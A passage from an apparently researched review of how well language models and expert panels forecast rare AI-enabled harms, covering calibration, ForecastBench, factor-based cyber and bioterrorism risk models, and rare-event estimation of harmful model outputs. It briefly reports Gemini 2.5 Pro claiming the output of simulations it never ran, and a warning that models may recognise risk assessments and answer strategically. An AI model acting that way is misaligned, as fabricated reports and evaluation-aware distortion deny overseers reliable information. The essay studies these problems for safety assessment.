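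Averaging repeated answers did little to reduce incoherence, because 95% of answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking all 14 questions about a stock in a single query removed nearly all of it. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same with questions on politics, economics and entertainment. When they asked related questions in separate chats, the answers broke the rule being tested more than half the time for almost every model and rule. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were inconsistent in 3 of 30 cases and Gemma 4 31B's in one.

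An analyst who wants usable numbers should therefore ask for P(S), P(H|S), P(H|not S) and P(H) together. However, the model can then make its answers agree by calculating P(H) from the other three. If P(H|S) is wrong, P(H) will be wrong too, and no contradiction will reveal the error. Asking in separate sessions beforehand shows how unstable the numbers are. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* also warns that forcing two conflicting forecasts to agree can improve one while making the other worse, and recommends examining the evidence and reasoning behind each.

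The experiments on linked questions and irrelevant remarks all used GPT-OSS-120B, so other models may give different results. Andrews and Sarkar also tested questions about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, where the guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, about four times the profit on next-day questions. Long-range forecasts of AI risk may have the same problem, although stock returns are a very different subject.

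### Updating on evidence

A model can give coherent answers and still respond wrongly to a warning sign. Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins, so that no model could recall the answer from training. They gave the model a starting probability for each of eight types of protein and the rules for calculating the probability of any laboratory result given each type. After each result, the model had to update its probabilities.

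By the end of the experiments, models that had to answer immediately gave the correct type a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than Bayes' rule would have given. When the same newer models could write out their reasoning first, their answers were almost exactly right. In a harder version that required computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro without a programming tool sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run. With the tool, it wrote a correct program and matched the Bayesian answer.

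A current reasoning model should be able to multiply odds of 0.003 by a likelihood ratio of 5, but in a risk forecast nobody supplies the ratio, and estimating it is the hard part. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared models' updates with likelihood ratios taken from the models themselves. In one example, they measured how much the phrase "I prefer reading social observers" changed a model's odds that a speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen instead of Shakespeare. They compared that change with how much more probable the model considered the phrase from an Austen reader than from a Shakespeare reader.

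Every model's probabilities moved in roughly the right direction but not far enough. For the models in Imran and colleagues' main results, the logarithm of the odds changed on average by 30% to 48% of what Bayes' rule required. At 48%, a likelihood ratio of 5 has the effect of one of about 2.2, and a base rate of 0.3% rises to 0.65% instead of 1.5%. Larger models generally came closer to the rule. But Imran and colleagues tested only models of up to about 14 billion parameters, with no training beyond predicting text, and could not explain the shortfall. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the much larger models that people now use for forecasting.

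*CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. More recently, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychological experiments with GPT-4o and Claude. The models' final estimates were close, though not identical, to those implied by their own starting probabilities and likelihoods. This is evidence against simple neglect, since a model that ignored its starting probabilities would not have come so close.

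Another experiment in the same paper had a more worrying result for rare harms. In it, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the model had given the evidence no chance of appearing if the hypothesis was false. With an infinite ratio, Bayes' rule turns any base rate above zero, including 0.3%, into certainty, even if the arithmetic is correct. An analyst can catch this error by making the model state how often the sign would appear in years without the harm.

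In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models playing a courtroom game updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule predicts, but their deviations from the rule persisted even when they were told to apply it.

### Calibration at the low end

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) compares language models' forecasts with outcomes on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. All the questions closed after the models' training data ended. The lowest group of forecasts covers probabilities from 0 to 10%.

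| Model | Forecasts below 10% | Average forecast | Share of events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 36% |

These models gave low probabilities to events that happened quite often. If Claude's forecasts had been correct and the events independent, the chance of seven or more of the 36 occurring would have been less than 1%. Qwen's forecasts were far worse, as about 26 of the 73 events it rated improbable occurred.

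The fifth model, GPT-5.2, gave only one forecast below 10%. Nel reports that it was the worst calibrated and concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, but GPT-5.2 seems to have misunderstood the prompt, which asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". It answered "no" to about three-quarters of the questions, yet gave "yes" a probability above 50% on 299 of the 300, so it was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. This mistake is much less likely to explain the low forecasts in the table, since a model would rarely choose an answer it thought had a 5% chance of being right.

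Forty per cent of the events in the sample happened, so the questions were not about rare events. A forecaster who gives a 4% chance to a sports result that should get 30% has misjudged the sport, and may or may not make the same mistake about epidemics. None of these studies reports calibration for forecasts below 5%. Measuring calibration across all forecasts from 0 to 10% as one group does not distinguish a forecast of 0.3% from one of 3%.

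### Explosive growth that breaks

Forecasting the size of a harm requires a whole probability distribution. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models produced worse long-horizon distributions for quantities that grow explosively and then turn.

The researchers first noticed this in forecasts about a computer strategy game. To find the cause, they simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced transmission. Each model was given 60 steps of the rising phase as unlabeled numbers. It then forecast five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for dates up to 210 steps ahead. The control series grew linearly and then dropped in the same way.

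Merrill and colleagues scored the distributions with the CRPS, which adds up squared errors over every possible threshold. They correlated accuracy with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability that combines many benchmarks. A positive number in the table means more capable models forecast better.

| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
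| Straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

The control shows that a sudden drop alone does not cause the reversal. More capable models detect exponential growth better and raise their 90th percentile to follow it, while their 10th percentile barely changes. If growth stops, the 90th percentile ends up far above the outcome. When growth is linear, extrapolating it causes limited error because the projection never gets very high.

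The measles data are the most convincing part of the study. Merrill and colleagues also found the reversal with Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but they had chosen those cases because the growth was known to have broken. For measles, they used every American state and season with enough data from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine, which gave 1,339 series. They gave each model the first 12 weeks of each series. The confidence intervals for the long-range correlations only just exclude zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Influenza, which overshoots less, showed no reversal.

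The problem did not show up in scores on yes-or-no questions. Suppose two models forecast the number of cases on some future date, and both give a 40% chance that it will exceed 1,000. The first puts its 90th percentile at 5,000 cases and the second at 5 million. The actual number is 500. On the question "Will there be more than 1,000 cases?", both models get a Brier score of 0.16. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds, including those above 1,000. The second model gives at least a 10% chance of exceeding each threshold between 1,000 and 5 million, so each one adds at least 0.01 to its score, for a total of at least about 50,000. The thresholds between 1,000 and 5,000 add at most 640 to the first model's score.

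The same thing happened in the strategy game, where more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) and worse on distributions at the longest horizon (−0.42). When the researchers converted the distributions into yes-or-no forecasts for the types of quantity that often fell, capability again appeared to help. The models with the worst upper tails could therefore score highest on a benchmark with only yes-or-no questions.

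Whether those tails are too high depends partly on how forecasts are scored. If 1,000 people fall ill, a forecast of 10,000 is off by 9,000 and a forecast of 100 by only 900, although both are off by a factor of ten. Merrill and colleagues note that on measles, the higher upper estimates came closer to the peaks of severe seasons but scored worse in the many ordinary seasons. A health agency that fears missing an epidemic more than overpreparing for one might prefer the higher estimates. Scoring on a logarithmic scale would treat the two errors equally and might reduce the reversal.

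Knowing the subject helped the models only in some cases. Naming the country and start date changed the correlation for Covid-19 from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis 46 times out of 48 when asked directly. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Later models may do better, but there was no evidence in the data that the problem was shrinking among the most capable models tested.

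These errors concerned the size of something already growing. If losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks were rising exponentially, a model asked for the distribution of losses in 2030 would face a similar task, and its 90th percentile might be far too high. The study gives much less reason to expect models to overestimate or underestimate the chance that an epidemic will start at all.

### Parity with superforecasters

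Models have improved quickly at forecasting ordinary questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on "dataset questions", generated from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and "market questions", taken from prediction sites. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in early July 2026, calculated that models should in theory match superforecasters in about six months. The post also questioned this figure, because it relied on a nine-month-old estimate of how much added tools improve a model's forecasts, and several people in the field thought that estimate was too low.

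Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data show no clear difference. The system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Seventeen entries outranked superforecasters on a preliminary table of dataset questions. Models have an advantage on these questions, which reward looking up data and establishing base rates.

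Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, especially when the confidence intervals are wide. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than superiority. It also acknowledges that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024. Models now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty that becomes less reliable over time.

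Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes that comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but several of its points are sound. The human forecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters usually discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, have little in common with the novel risks that worry governments. Good Judgment's earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions with known answers are mostly short-term.

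These objections limit what can be concluded from parity, but they don't show that superforecasters would win a fairer contest. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat bots in four successive quarterly competitions on Metaculus, three of them by a statistically significant margin. The last of these ended in mid-2025, too long ago to settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

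Good Judgment also asks whether the models are forecasting at all. Participants see the market price when they answer a market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, examined this using 423,396 forecasts from the benchmark. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for running 527 tests. Without the correction, only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median beat the market, and the superforecasters' result is based on 57 questions.

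The test compared the entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt and more accurate. Dominus is therefore not quite right to describe the 442 as doing worse than the price they were shown. By the published scores, 239 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than the newer price, and 204, about three-quarters, did no better than the older one. Dominus's conclusion still holds in a weaker form, since those 204 entries would have done at least as well by copying the price in the prompt.

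The market price also accounts for most of the skill of the institute's own baseline models. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The best systems search for information and may depend on the price much less. But few markets offer a well-informed price for an AI-assisted epidemic, so a good score on market questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting such events.

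ForecastBench could still be used to test models' forecasts of small probabilities. Dominus notes that half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Researchers could withhold those prices from a model and check how often events happen when it assigns them a probability of 1%, 2% or 5%. The institute also plans to add questions that require several points on a probability distribution, which researchers could use to look for the error that Merrill and colleagues found.

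### Testing models on the harms themselves

None of the studies covered here tests how well language models forecast rare AI-enabled harms given warning signs. The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes models' forecasts of catastrophes on its dashboard, so people may use these forecasts before anyone has tested how good they are.

Researchers could easily run part of the test by asking a model for four estimates in separate sessions: the chance that AI matches top virologists on a new test, the risk of an epidemic if it does, the risk if it doesn't, and the overall risk. As with human panels, replacing the virology result with something irrelevant, such as a record score at chess, would show how much of any rise in the estimated risk comes from merely mentioning a sign.

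Researchers could test models' accuracy in simulated worlds, as Morris described for human forecasters. Merrill and colleagues already have models forecast events in a strategy game. A researcher could design a game in which catastrophe follows a warning sign 1.5% of the time, then have a model read reports from 10,000 games where the sign had appeared and estimate the risk of catastrophe. About 150 of those games would end in catastrophe, compared with 30 if the risk were 0.3%, so the results would clearly show which of the two forecasts was more accurate. Good performance in the game might not carry over to real pathogens or cyberattacks, but the test would measure calibration at the low probabilities typical of rare harms.

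## Risk models built from many estimated steps

A panel that gives a 1.5% chance of an epidemic combines many judgements in its members' heads, where nobody else can inspect them. A quantitative risk model writes the judgements down separately and combines them by calculation. For deliberate attacks, the usual formula is

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(every step succeeds) × damage per success

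Analysts first estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then estimate each factor again, assuming attackers have an AI system that can pass a particular test. The difference between the two totals is the risk AI adds.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out this approach, which borrows from nuclear safety. Its companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. Both came out in December 2025, with Malcolm Murray of the research organisation SaferAI as first author.

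### A ransomware attack, factor by factor

In two of the nine scenarios, criminals break into a company through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. They steal and encrypt its data, then demand money to unlock the data and keep it private. The target is a small company in one scenario and a large one in the other, so analysts can see whether AI would let the same criminals take on better-defended victims.

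The starting values come from government agencies, security firms and news reports, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which later repeated the ransomware estimates with language models, gives two of these values: 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000. A successful attack therefore earns $165,000 on average.

Murray and colleagues take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting in, running malicious code and moving through the network. They leave out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. For each remaining tactic, an expert gives a single probability of success, even if the attacker must use the tactic several times. The attack succeeds only if every one of these tactics does, and there is no partial success.

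Two benchmarks connect these factors to AI. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors again for tasks of increasing difficulty, each time assuming that the task was the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. They did this in two rounds, with a discussion in between.

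Each expert gave a most likely value and a range. The analysts fit a curve to these answers. For a probability, the curve is a beta distribution, which can take many shapes but stays between 0 and 1. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value from each curve, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a distribution of yearly damage that reflects the experts' disagreements.

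The table shows what a single draw might look like. Only the ransom comes from the study. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 24 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 75 |
| Getting in | 25% | 35% |
| Running malicious code | 80% | 80% |
| Moving through the network | 50% | 60% |
| Stealing and encrypting the data | 80% | 80% |
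| Successful attacks per year | 80 | 242 |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $165,000 |
| Total ransom per year | $13.2 million | $39.9 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but the total triples. Someone who judged AI's help one step at a time could easily miss the combined increase.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage, and systems able to solve every benchmark task raised it further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. The seven-of-nine result is weak evidence that AI helps attackers in general, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. They also assumed that all the attackers used AI and that no safeguard stopped them. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

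The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a 25% chance of success can at most quadruple, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The benchmarks consist of hacking puzzles, which are poor evidence of how many people will turn to crime, so they are least useful for estimating the factors that could raise the total most.

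### What a solved puzzle is worth

Earlier in 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried linking a benchmark to risk for a single step in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked experts how likely it was that a criminal group attacking a large American company would develop working malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI. The experts saw five Cybench puzzles in order of difficulty, measured by the fastest human team's solving time, and had 15 minutes for each.

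Nine experts attended. Two left early, and the organisers excluded two others who had misread the question, which left five people's estimates for the harder puzzles. The experts worked in two groups. Each group's average final answers for the first four puzzles were as follows.

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
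| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Overall, the experts thought that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

Some participants said they felt tempted to raise their estimate with each new puzzle because they knew the puzzles were getting harder. Even so, two of the five people who answered throughout lowered their estimates between the second and third puzzles, and the average for the five barely moved. The order could still have inflated the later answers, and organisers could check this by showing the puzzles to another group in random order.

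The disagreement between the groups matters more. Group A argued that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied that puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware involves many messy problems at once. If the other factors stay the same, an AI that can solve the fourth puzzle multiplies the expected damage by 2.3 on Group A's estimate and by 1.3 on Group B's. Testing AI on more puzzles would not settle this disagreement. The biology panels went wrong on a similar question when they used AI's test scores to infer how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring directly how much AI helps people do the work.

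### An epidemic in six factors

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI, applies the same idea to epidemics caused by lone attackers (one to five people). It multiplies six factors: the number of people with the education and money to try, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past practical obstacles and the police, the share who would want to, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

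The AI scenario assumes that, in a randomised trial, the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months is ten percentage points higher with AI. It also assumes that expert judges rate attack plans made with AI's help as satisfactory. The table shows how Righetti's central estimates change for three groups.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
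|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million able to | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti puts the operational success rate at 67% for the biologists and 33% for everyone else. He puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%. Multiplying the central values gives a yearly risk of 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it. His simulation, which draws from the full range for each factor, gives a median of 0.15% without AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and about 1.0% with it (90% range 0.15% to 13%).

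The report's summary page gives the rise from 0.1% to 0.6% as the author's conclusion, but in the full report it is the median judgement of 11 reviewers (six specialists and five superforecasters). They were commenting on Righetti's analysis, so their broad agreement with him is weaker support than 11 independent estimates would be. The model also drew on the survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, so treating a match with the survey panel's answers as further support would count some of the same evidence twice.

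Separating the factors reveals details that are lost in a single number. On the central values, PhD biologists account for about 70% of the risk without AI, but graduates account for 63% of it with AI. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that AI doubles the share of able non-biologists who would try. If that share stayed the same, the risk with AI would be 0.8% instead of 1.4%. A critic can dispute this assumption while accepting the model's assumptions about laboratory skills.

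Researchers can also test the first condition. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with mid-2025 models did no better on the core tasks than novices without them, so there was no sign of a ten-point gain from those models. The trial doesn't match the condition exactly, because it lasted eight weeks, split the work into separate tasks and was not limited to science graduates.

### Language models in place of experts

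The nine cybersecurity experts covered only one scenario, and large risk models can have hundreds of factors. Murray and colleagues therefore also used language models as simulated experts, and had one human expert check the results for implausible values.

Lorenz and Fritz describe a full version of the procedure, in which a single language model plays five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. The five answer in Delphi rounds, and a sixth copy of the model summarises their reasons between rounds. Fritz also worked on the ransomware study, so this check is only partly independent.

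In the first test, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and had the simulated panel predict it from other agents' scores. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average score was off by 12 to 20. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, so the panels were using prior information about the agents. An error of five points is small for a success rate of 40%, but it doesn't show that the panel can tell 0.3% from 3%.

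The simulated panels also agreed with human experts on most questions. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's answers differed from Group A's by 5.0 points on average, much less than the 16.6 points between the two human groups. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher risk estimates, which differed from Group A's by 12.8 points on average. The largest gap was on the third puzzle, where the simulated panels' estimates were 51% to 61% and the humans' were 30% to 39%. The human experts had noticed that this puzzle took a long time without being especially difficult, while the models may have treated the long solving time as a sign of difficulty.

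For ransomware, the simulated panels' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of the number of attackers and attempts were not. Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases in these numbers than the humans did if attackers had very capable AI. In the study by Murray and colleagues, by contrast, the simulated experts estimated a lower total risk than the human panel. The choice of language model may explain some of the difference between the studies. Lorenz and Fritz found that after discussion, two roles played by the same model differed by only 0.5 points on average, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.4, so five simulated experts who agree may provide little more evidence than one.

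One disagreement between the simulated and human experts came from the wording of a question. The briefing listed the 30% payment rate and the $550,000 payment separately, and the experts had to say how AI would change the payment. Most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who paid nothing. A risk model that multiplies by the payment rate again would then have put the ransom at less than a third of its correct value. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the models' reasoning, and after they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Being able to ask again is an advantage over a human panel, which is hard to reconvene. However, they read the reasoning because the answers differed from the humans', so they would probably have missed a misreading that happened to produce agreement.

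Forecasts that match those of experts can still be inaccurate, because the experts may be wrong. The 77 forecasters who predicted the laboratory trial expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed, but 5.2% did. A simulated panel that reproduced their forecasts exactly would have been just as far off. Language models also learn from text that specialists write, so they may share the specialists' mistakes. A model's agreement with specialists is therefore weaker evidence than a second opinion from someone with different information.

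Using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems creates a further problem. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that more capable models may recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment, and could then give biased or strategic answers. Lorenz and Fritz's tests would not detect this, since a model could answer benchmark questions honestly and distort its answers only in the actual risk assessment.

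### What the multiplication leaves out

Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 report draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of its authors, including Murray, helped develop the SaferAI method, which means much of the criticism comes from people who know the models well.

Most current models reportedly assume, rarely with justification, that errors in their factors are independent. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, and analysts think AI is equally likely to give attackers a 40% or an 80% chance of success at each, given success at the earlier ones. If a simulation draws the chance for each step separately, the average chance of completing the attack is 7.8%. If the steps are all at 40% or all at 80%, the average is 16.9%, and there is an even chance that the true figure is 33%. Correcting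 for this takes more estimates, because ten factors have 45 pairs that might be correlated.

A risk model covers only the routes to harm that its builders thought to include. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models may in effect give lower bounds on total risk. Righetti says much the same of his own estimate, which excludes states, larger groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax. A company can't use a lower bound to show that its total risk is below some limit. The estimate for a single scenario can still be too high, because most models treat defences as fixed, while real companies repair their software and may use AI to do it.

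Estimates of extreme damage also depend on which probability distribution the analyst chooses, even when several fit the experts' answers. Suppose experts say that a typical attack costs $100,000 and that one in 20 costs more than $1 million. A lognormal distribution, a common choice for losses, fits both answers and gives an average loss of about $266,000. A Pareto distribution, which has a fatter tail, fits them equally well, but its average is infinite. One attack in 10,000 would cost more than $18 million under the lognormal distribution and more than $500 million under the Pareto.

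The epidemic model's figure of 14,000 expected deaths a year with AI is the median of its simulated results, but a decision based on expected deaths requires the mean. The 5% of results that exceed 305,000 add more than 15,000 to the mean by themselves, and the rest of the published range brings it to at least 22,000.

### Checking a model before the harm occurs

Ordinary cyberattacks are common enough to check a model against, but even for these, workshop participants said that sources differ widely on the damage and seldom record whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers use AI, the baseline without it will also become harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues suggest several partial checks but don't claim to have solved these problems.

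Analysts can test single factors, such as the assumed success rate for novices, in a laboratory trial, even though no such trial can test the overall estimate of, say, a 1% yearly risk of an epidemic. They can also vary each factor over its plausible range to see which ones change the result. In Righetti's model, better evidence on how many people would attempt an attack would help a great deal, but the number of biologists with PhDs hardly needs refining because it accounts for so little of the risk with AI.

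Another suggestion is to build several models with different structures and compare them. Even if their totals differ, they may rank the same safeguard as most helpful. This is plausible because, when a model simply multiplies its estimates, an error in the number of attackers changes the total by the same factor with and without a safeguard. If the true number is ten times the estimate, a safeguard that halves the success rate still halves the damage. The models are therefore more trustworthy for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since a legal threshold depends on the total, which is the least certain output. Models built using the same experts or benchmarks can also produce similar results because they share the same errors.

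### Testing the experts first

Organisers can also test the experts who supply the estimates. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know. For each quantity, they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below a well-calibrated expert's 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

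To compare an expert's record with these shares, the organisers calculate

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in each of the four intervals, p is the share that should have, and Σ means adding up over the intervals. They then work out how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, and that probability is the expert's accuracy score.

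With 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An overconfident expert whose ranges miss half the true values, with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.0001. The organisers weight each expert by the product of this score and a second one that rewards narrow ranges. The second score usually varies much less between experts, so the overconfident expert has almost no influence on the result.

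Weighting does not always change the answer. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, the specialists' weighted and equally weighted medians were both about 120 mm. The estimates from both simulated panels were roughly 65 mm.

Suitable questions for testing experts' calibration on rare AI-enabled harms are hard to find. Unpublished results of laboratory trials would work, as would last year's ransom payments, but 20 such questions are only enough to check whether an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles are about right, not whether the expert's 0.1% should be 0.01%. Language models could answer thousands of questions, enough to check much smaller probabilities, and early results suggest that they need this testing. When simulated experts predicted benchmark scores, their stated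 ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A risk model that used those ranges as 90% ranges would therefore understate its uncertainty, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals.

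## What test results and near misses say about larger harms

Analysts can get some of the numbers in a risk model from data instead of expert judgment. They can run an AI system many times to measure how often it misbehaves, and study real incidents to estimate how close each one came to disaster. Both kinds of evidence concern events smaller than the harm itself. To estimate the risk of that harm, analysts also need the probabilities that such events would lead to it, which are usually harder to measure.

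### From a thousand test requests to a million

A developer might send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and see no harmful answers. By the rule of three, this excludes failure rates above about 0.3%, but a rate of 0.2% would still produce two million harmful answers in a billion such requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) warns that people now use these models so much that events almost impossible to observe in testing will happen often enough to matter.

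Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from a small test. A model that refuses a request might still comply once in 10,000 attempts, so they estimate that probability for each request instead of recording a single answer. They call it the request's elicitation probability. Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest values, and these values rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, the pattern is

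−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest values in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts one of three patterns under fairly general conditions, and this is one of them.

Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The predicted probability for the worst request is therefore about 0.2% among 10,000 requests, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

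Small risks from many requests can also add up, as small yearly risks do over many years. If the model answers a million requests once each, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

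The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method is therefore useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but a single forecast is weak evidence that a failure has a one-in-a-million chance.

Jones and colleagues' experiments covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is an increase of six. In a related experiment, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so when they extrapolated further. The researchers also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Developers could partly correct for this by continuing to measure after release.

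### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Sampling a one-in-a-billion failure directly would take billions of runs. A technique called multilevel splitting needs far fewer. Researchers first choose a score s that measures how close a run comes to the failure, and a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on, with the failure at the last one. Then

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂) × …

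A computer generates, say, 1,000 cases and sets the first level so that a tenth of them reach it. It discards the rest, copies the cases that remain, and varies the copies at random while keeping them above that level. It then sets the next level in the same way. After nine rounds at 10% each, the estimated probability of reaching the final level is one in a billion.

Analysts use the same formula for the steps of an attack, but here a computer measures each factor. Errors still multiply, so if each of the nine factors is 20% too high, the estimate will be about five times too high.

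In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared a splitting method with earlier estimators on three very small language models. Each method estimated how often random text would make a particular token the model's top choice. The reference probabilities, from about four billion random inputs, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

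| How the method works | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Searches for inputs that trigger the event | Often finds none and returns zero |
| Recombines parts of the model's internal states as if they were independent | Overestimates, most of all for the rarest events |
| Splits the event into levels | Closest to the truth on average, but widely scattered, with some large underestimates |

To compare these methods, Parulekar and Liu needed a score that remained finite when an estimate was zero. The logarithmic score does not, and setting a floor on it makes it improper. They used

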